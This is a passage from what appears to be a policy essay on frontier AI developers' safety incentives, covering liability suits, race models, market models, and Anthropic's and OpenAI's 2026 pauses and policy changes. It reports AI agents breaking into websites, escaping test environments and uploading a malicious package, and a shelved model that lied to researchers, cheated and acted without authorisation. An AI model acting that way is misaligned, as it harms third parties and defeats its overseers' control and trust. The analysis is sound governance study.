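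The number of cases has grown quickly. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated about a dozen of them, including the Raines', in one proceeding. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself.

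Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits the same week, including a proposed class action over children's data.

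When KQED reported on the families on 1 December 2026, it was still an open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible for the deaths. But the threat of liability has come sooner than it did for social media companies. The Raines sued within months of their son's death, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, whereas Instagram was more than 15 years old when a jury first held Meta liable to a young user. Section 230 may also protect AI developers less than social media companies, because the developers' own models write the replies.

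In October several senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The senators were using the incentive assumption as a reason to legislate, and they evidently think the existing incentive is too weak.

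### The copyright settlement

A lawsuit has already led one frontier developer to pay a large sum, though for copying books rather than injuring people. Authors accused Anthropic of downloading their work from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

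Most of the five conditions held unusually well in the Anthropic case. Lawyers could find out which books Anthropic had downloaded and match each one to its owner. American copyright law also lets courts award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, without proof of what the owner lost, so in theory Anthropic could have owed about $75 billion. A family that sues over a death has no comparable award set by law and must prove both the cause and the loss. The settlement shows that the law can make an AI developer pay when the violations are easy to count. It is much weaker evidence that the law can do the same for injuries, and Anthropic had already trained its models by the time it paid.

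### Paying for a catastrophe

Frontier developers, or the large companies behind them, can afford most ordinary damages, but the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what they can pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, which is roughly 80 times Meta's revenue in 2025.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model that could help someone start a similar epidemic. An extra safeguard would cost $1 billion and reduce the chance of the epidemic by one in 1,000. The safeguard is worth $16 billion to society (one thousandth of $16 trillion). But the company can lose only what it owns, so the safeguard saves it at most $500 million in expected damages, even if a court were certain to trace the epidemic to it and make it pay at once. A company that considered only liability would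 leave the safeguard out.

The AI developer's managers and their families would have to live through the epidemic too, so they have a reason to care beyond the company's finances. The gas company's managers had less reason to care because they could live far from the gas store. But each of the AI developer's managers would bear only a tiny part of the total harm, and may reasonably expect a rival to release a similar model anyway.

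Harm from frontier AI can be easier to stop than harm in the earlier cases, or impossible to stop. The developer of a hosted model can correct it or switch it off for every user within hours, which the maker of a faulty kettle cannot do. But nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it, and switching off a model that helped to start an epidemic would not stop the epidemic.

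Because damages come too late for such harms, the four nonprofits want a court to order developers to stop the conduct that the nonprofits consider dangerous. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that such suits could succeed before a disaster. If one did, a judge would in effect be imposing an ex ante rule without the technical staff that a regulator would have.

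### Which AI harms fall under Thierer's exception

Many AI harms are close relatives of the earlier ones:

| AI harm | Closest earlier case | Can remedies after the event work? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence or self-harm | Social media | Partly, but they come after the injury |
| Wrong medical advice | Theranos's blood tests | Yes, if someone notices the error |
| Help with scams | Meta's scam advertisements | Weakly, since users and victims are hard to connect |
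| An agent that breaks into a website | A data breach | Often, if the owner detects it and can identify the developer |
| Help with starting an epidemic | None of the cases, though scientists feared one in 1974 | No |
| Permanent loss of control over an AI system | None | No |

Thierer's exception matters for the last two dangers. An epidemic would plainly have three of the five features he lists, since it would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about whether AI makes one highly probable or immediate. The same is true of losing control over a system that its developers can't shut down. Neither danger clearly qualifies if a harm must have all five features, but both do if being catastrophic and irreversible is enough. In that case, Thierer's own doctrine would allow governments to act before release.

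The break-ins fall between the two groups. The damage so far looks like ordinary computer crime, but agents that act against their developer's wishes are also an early, mild form of the loss of control that worries people most. These are the kind of small failures that permissive authors want society to learn from, but the learning is useful only if developers report the incidents and later ones are not much bigger.

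### The race to be first

When a rival is close behind, the cost of a precaution includes the customers a developer loses during the delay as well as the money it spends. A two-month safety test might cost $20 million to run. If a competitor launches during those months and takes $1 billion of the developer's business, the test costs $1.02 billion in total, and the developer needs a much stronger reason to run it.

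*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, which in the simplest version is a random number that nobody knows in advance, including the team itself. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

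Suppose two teams can each have any capability from 0 to 1, and each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster.

1. Both start with a safety level of 80 per cent. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and so a 40 per cent chance of building a working AI.
2. One team cuts its safety to 70 per cent. Its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its chance of success to about 42 per cent. The other team's chance of success falls to about 32 per cent.
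3. The other team cuts its own safety to catch up, and they continue in this way until both reach 50 per cent.
4. Neither now gains from a change. Cutting to 40 per cent would reduce a team's chance of success from 25 to about 24 per cent, and so would going back up to 60 per cent.

The race therefore ends in disaster half the time, and each team has a 25 per cent chance of success. If both were completely safe, each would have a 50 per cent chance. Both teams care about avoiding disaster and would prefer the safer race, but each does better by cutting its own safety if the other's level of safety stays the same.

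In general, the teams settle on a safety level of μ/(e × n), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ is the highest possible capability, and e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 20 per cent and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Each team is then less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, because it has only a one-in-five chance of winning, but a small cut in safety still improves that chance by as much as it does with two teams.

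Motives make a large difference in this model. If enmity is 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears, but five teams still face a 60 per cent risk. This is a problem for the permissive view, which favours many competitors so that customers can leave a dangerous one. Two teams also choose complete safety, even at full enmity, if capability ranges up to 2 instead of 1, because cutting corners then gains them relatively little.

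Less intuitively, knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability before choosing, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak gambles. This result concerns information about capability, and the model includes no customers or regulators, so it is not an argument against telling them how safe an AI system is.

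### An experiment with a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar race for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units (£2).

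A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In a nine-round race with the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would average about 7 each. But a player who made a single Unsafe move against a rival who stayed Safe would win the whole prize with a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, and would average about 99 units.

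Players chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of decisions after the first round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in about 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

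In analyses they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen it. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 per cent of the time.

The evidence for the effect in the title, that falling behind leads to Unsafe play, is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third, but this was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

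Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Players' carelessness also didn't hurt anyone else, whereas a real AI accident would. People playing for £2 may also behave differently from executives with billions of dollars and their reputations at stake. Still, the finding about copying a rival's Unsafe move suggests that one careless developer could make others less careful, even if none of them particularly likes taking risks.

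### When customers pay for safety

The opposite argument is that business customers give AI providers a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. The provider pays nothing, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model.

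The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates its fees with each agency. The agencies can add more safety training before they compete for travellers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. Agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than they would if they were trying to maximize the industry's combined profit. In Tsoy's formulas, if there are five agencies and their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, each agency gains 2.3 times as much from reducing its accident costs as the whole industry does.

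This is a precise version of the permissive argument, and it does not depend on anyone caring about safety. But it does not imply that more competition always means more safety. In the same example, going from two agencies to five cuts what each gains from safety by about a third, because each sells less, so total spending on safety can fall. Spending rises again once there are so many agencies that the provider does most of the safety work itself, because it can charge all of them for the same improvement. The provider may also spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit when they bargain over fees.

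Tsoy also finds that moving some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider would not change how much anyone spends on safety, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost. This result depends on the provider and the agencies having a contract, which lets them bargain over who pays. A scam victim has no contract with either, and the scammer, who is also a customer, would pay more for a model with fewer safeguards.

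### Why the two models disagree

| Assumption | Race model | Market model |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | The first team takes it all | Several companies share the market |
| What safety costs | Speed | Money |
| Who suffers from an accident | Every team | The company that uses the AI |
| Who rewards safety | Nobody | Business customers, through higher fees |
| The worst accident | A disaster for everyone | A penalty or lost reputation |

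Tsoy's result depends on the agencies bearing the cost of accidents and knowing which models reduce them. Tsoy in effect assumes that the first four of the five conditions hold, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. Armstrong and colleagues assume that being first is worth nearly everything and that safety brings no sales. If buyers in their model paid enough extra for a safe AI, or if second place were worth almost as much as first, a team would gain much less by cutting safety.

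Each set of assumptions fits part of the AI industry. Tsoy's model fits everyday errors better, because a bank that buys a customer-service model can test it, will hear about its mistakes and can often switch to another provider. The race model fits better when developers believe that the first company to build a much more capable AI will keep its lead, and when the danger is one that customers don't pay to avoid. A bank has good reason to pay for a chatbot that won't misquote interest rates, but little reason to pay extra for one that won't help a stranger start an epidemic, since the bank would bear only a tiny share of the harm and its rivals would get the same protection without paying.

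## What have frontier AI developers done when safety was costly?

Frontier developers have given up weeks of work and a lot of computing power for safety. In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release within weeks. But developers have also loosened promises that could have required much larger sacrifices. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models, and OpenAI's rules let it relax some requirements if a rival releases something dangerous. Most of this conduct is consistent with both concern for safety and fear of lawsuits and bad publicity.

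### What a sacrifice can reveal

A costly decision is stronger evidence that a developer puts safety first when a self-interested company would have been less likely to make the same decision. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer puts safety first, and the developer then pauses training after an accident. If a developer that puts safety first would pause 90 per cent of the time, and one that feared only lawsuits and bad press would pause 60 per cent of the time, the pause should raise the estimate from 50 per cent to just 60. If the self-interested developer would pause only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent.

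Decisions that outsiders would never have noticed are therefore especially useful evidence. Anthropic described one in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained a large lead with the public. Concerns about liability and reputation don't explain Anthropic's decision well, since few people knew the model existed. However, the account is Anthropic's own, and nobody in spring 2022 knew how much a chatbot would be worth. Like the scientists who paused their gene-splicing work in 1974, Anthropic held back before there was much money to be made.

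### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

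The new safeguards also cost money. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing it covers, so monitoring $1 billion of work would cost about $200 million. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the company told The Register it would not pass this cost directly to customers. Most customers cannot see this precaution, as with the gas company's wall.

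The September pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a gap in the filters around its test environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI had allegedly taken days to notice the July attack. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the training run in which the incident occurred.

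Fear of liability or concern for reputation could explain both pauses. Breaking into other people's computers can lead to lawsuits, and OpenAI's agents had also entered government websites without authorisation. The public also already knew about Hugging Face. The pauses may have cost less than they seem to. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Computers that are not training a model can sometimes serve customers instead, and ChatGPT stayed on sale throughout.

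OpenAI did lose time, though, and it later wrote that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The September pause is slightly better evidence of care than the earlier one because the incident was minor. A company worried only about lawsuits might have fixed the gap in its filters without pausing.

Anthropic said in August that it did not need such a pause because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had escaped from badly configured test environments run by outside partners. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic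 then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

Two of the companies that Anthropic's models had affected learned of it only when Anthropic told them. A developer that feared only lawsuits would have had some reason to keep quiet, so fear of liability explains this disclosure less well than it explains a pause. Concern for reputation may still explain it, since OpenAI's incident had drawn attention to such escapes and a leak would probably have looked worse than voluntary disclosure.

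### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, but also more likely to do things nobody had authorised. It had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

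This was a sacrifice for OpenAI, because GPT-6.1 Astra was a big improvement at working without human help. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a very capable model to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the sacrifice only delayed its product line by weeks.

A purely commercial company might also have shelved this model. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts doesn't want one that lies or exceeds its instructions. Tsoy's market model, in which business customers reward safety, explains the decision about as well as concern for safety does. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House. A harder test of whether a developer puts safety first would be an AI model that customers like but that mostly endangers other people.

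OpenAI has been less willing to let outsiders check its work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside safety researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot programme the company announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published the first major safety framework, a document that sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals did.

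Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

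The accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026), gives three further reasons:

- Its danger levels turned out to be hard to measure. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but the tests don't prove that they are dangerous either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to meet the highest security standards. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

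Commercial pressure also played a part. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, listed in an appendix. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

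| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
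| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Suppose Anthropic and three competitors are all about to build a highly capable model. Two of the competitors have excellent safeguards and the third has almost none. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. If all four companies had the same policy, one careless company would release the others from their promises.

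Anthropic's argument has some force. If it stopped for a year and nobody else did, the world would still get its rivals' models but would lose a year of Anthropic's safety research. But any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can argue this way, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic gave up the promise before it became burdensome to keep. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and that it had introduced its previous level of safeguards alone and at reasonable cost.

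A company might withdraw a safety promise because it cares about safety and trusts itself more than its rivals, or simply because it wants to stay in the race. Liability could be another reason, since states have sued Meta and OpenAI over their safety claims, and a company can't break a promise it has withdrawn. Reputation was a reason not to withdraw. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

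The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and admit when it considers a risk high even if its rivals' models are just as risky. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, as any company is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the competitor appendix.

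### Other developers' clauses about rivals

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's announcement made this conditional on first confirming that the danger in the world had really changed, then disclosing the adjustment publicly, checking that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

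Those conditions are stricter than a right to copy the rival, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Suppose a rival's model already helps amateurs make a dangerous virus. OpenAI could reason that a second such model adds little risk, because anyone who wanted the help could already get it. That may be true of the second model and even the third, but each release gives criminals another set of safeguards to try to defeat.

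Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that it might not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies therefore made some of their caution depend on their rivals' caution, much as the teams do in the race model.

OpenAI is now rewriting its framework and has moved towards asking for common rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposed that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November the company called for shared limits, arguing that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. A company that cared about safety would want such rules because they make it easier to be cautious without falling behind, but so would a company that had just paused and wanted its rivals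 held back too.

### Promises to governments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a scoring guide to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

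These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A developer that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would still score zero. Because the weights are among a developer's most valuable property, it has a selfish reason to guard them and a good reason not to publish the details. Still, the low scores mean the public could not tell whether most companies had kept this promise.

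At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say when a risk would be intolerable. Twelve companies later published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos et al., 2025) assessed them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor already did.

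Publishing a framework is also easier than following one when a launch is near. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety document for the model until about three weeks later. Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians accused Google that August of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. Nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone.

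The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received grades around D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

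The American companies faced much the same courts, so if fear of liability explained most of their conduct, Meta and xAI should have scored closer to Anthropic. The difference may come from their leaders' attitudes or from their customers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and has more to gain from a reputation for safety than a social media company does. Companies also earn credit on the index for openness, and the grades predate the pauses and policy changes of 2026.

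### Drift without bad intentions

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can also become less safe without anyone deciding to put profit first. Normalization of deviance happens when people break a safety norm, see no disaster follow, and gradually come to treat the breach as normal. The idea comes from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. By the night before the fatal launch, managers in effect wanted proof that the flight was unsafe before they would stop it.

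Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in three past disasters, and look for each of them in AI companies:

| Mechanism | Past disaster | What they point to in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger*'s launch schedule had slipped several times | Competition among developers and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Earlier shuttles had survived damaged seals | Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
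| Structural secrecy | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant dealt with faults informally, so others did not learn of them | Safety researchers have left companies, saying that products came first |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 Max | Developers write, test and enforce their own frameworks |

The evidence on the disasters is strong, because official investigators had access to documents and witnesses. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies, which found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The evidence on AI is much thinner. It consists mostly of public documents, departures and the Hugging Face incident, and doesn't include observation of how a developer makes release decisions. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the three disasters can't show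 how often drift ends in disaster.

Some of the developers' own disclosures fit the theory. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training with tools unmonitored. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the deadline to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to protect against. In February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold.

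Each change had a plausible reason. To an outsider, the changes could be either normalization of deviance or a company's honest corrections to rules it wrote before it understood the technology. A researcher could distinguish the two by checking whether corrections tightened the rules about as often as they loosened them. OpenAI's decisions in September count against normalization of deviance, because the company treated a minor escape and a model's unauthorised actions as reasons to stop.

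The managers who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed it was safe, so drift can lead to unsafe decisions despite good intentions, as ambition may have done in Jesse Gelsinger's trial. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend safety teams that can delay a release without product managers overruling them, and outside evaluators who don't depend on the developer for money or access.

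### Resignations and the statement on Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports (2026).

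People who resign from these companies usually give up a large salary, so a resignation is good evidence that the person is sincere. It is weaker evidence about the company, because thousands of colleagues saw some of the same things and stayed. Robinson's criticism deserves more weight on how the company describes its own risks, since the person in charge of safety reports sees that. Resignations can also change a company's motives, because if the most worried employees leave, those who remain will on average be more comfortable with the pace.

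On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawn commitment to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web (2026). More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

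The number of signatures measures how widely people share this judgement, not whether it is correct. Another signer, Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index had given Anthropic a C+, the joint-highest grade, less than a year before. The two judgements are compatible, because a company can get the highest grade even if every company is failing to prepare for a catastrophe. Anthropic had argued in August that its commitment to developing AI safely hadn't changed. It says its position in the race lets it do safety research and influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic and its critics agree that it is racing, so that fact alone can't test this defence.

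### Who can stop a release

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Delaware law, under which both are registered, lets shareholders but not members of the public sue over that balance. Each company has therefore added its own structure to protect its public purpose from investors.

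Anthropic described its structure in October 2026, when it filed to go public. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. They keep that control until fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

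OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit still controls the business. Under the restructuring completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It owned about 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring was completed. Peters reported in 2024 that a safety committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns.

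| Structure | What it can block | What it can't block |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Directors it doesn't want in the seats it fills, outside reviewers it doesn't trust, and a risk report that relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous | An ordinary release or a change to the safety policy, except through the directors it elects |
| The founders' share | Outside investors who want to outvote the founders | Risky decisions that the founders favour |
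| OpenAI's foundation | Directors who neglect the mission | Risks that its directors never hear about |
| OpenAI's safety committee | A release that it considers unsafe | Dangers inside the company before release, unless it also steps in during training |

The founders' share would protect a company like the caring gas company from its investors, but it would not protect outsiders if the founders themselves wanted to skip the wall. Anthropic's founders have each promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which they can do without losing their votes. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a risky launch, although the causes they support would still benefit from a higher share price.

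The trust is more independent of profit than the founders are, but it learns about risks mainly from the company. In ordinary cases, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve a risk report and then send it to the trust. In April 2026, the company gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The trust's power over the board has no end date, but amendments could weaken it.

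OpenAI's foundation has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees are not supposed to have. If a risky model raised OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a 26 per cent stake would be worth $26 billion more, which the foundation could spend on its charitable work. To limit this conflict, Delaware's attorney general required directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when deciding on safety. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of them would have to overrule themselves to overrule the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company's leaders reject advice from its internal safety group, and the committee oversees their decisions.

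OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its strongest power, firing the chief executive, once. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. The dispute was not simply about safety, and employees worried about a particular model might side with the board next time. But a director considering blocking a profitable release has to weigh whether employees, many of whom own shares, would leave with the chief executive.

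## Can regulators' motives be trusted more than developers'?

Regulators have some motives that conflict with public safety. An official may want a job in the industry, a quiet career or a victory over a company the government dislikes. A defender of permissive innovation can answer doubts about developers' motives by questioning regulators' motives. This is probably the best reply the permissive doctrines have, and the American government strengthened it in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and did not publish its reasons. But the reply supports checks on official power more than it supports a permissive default, which also relies on officials to deal with harm.

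### Public choice and regulatory capture

Economists ordinarily assume that companies pursue their own interests, and public choice theory assumes the same of voters, politicians and officials. On this view, someone who compares a selfish developer with a selfless regulator is comparing a real institution with an imaginary one. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) calls this mistake the "nirvana fallacy", a term from the economist Harold Demsetz.

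In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. This happens because a few companies often collect the gains from a rule while millions of people share the cost. Suppose a rule keeps new competitors out of the market for AI subscriptions and adds $2 a year to the bills of 200 million customers. Four established companies share the extra $400 million. Each could spend almost $100 million a year lobbying for the rule and still profit, but hardly any customer would spend an afternoon fighting it to save $2. The companies can present the rule as a safety measure, and may believe that it is one.

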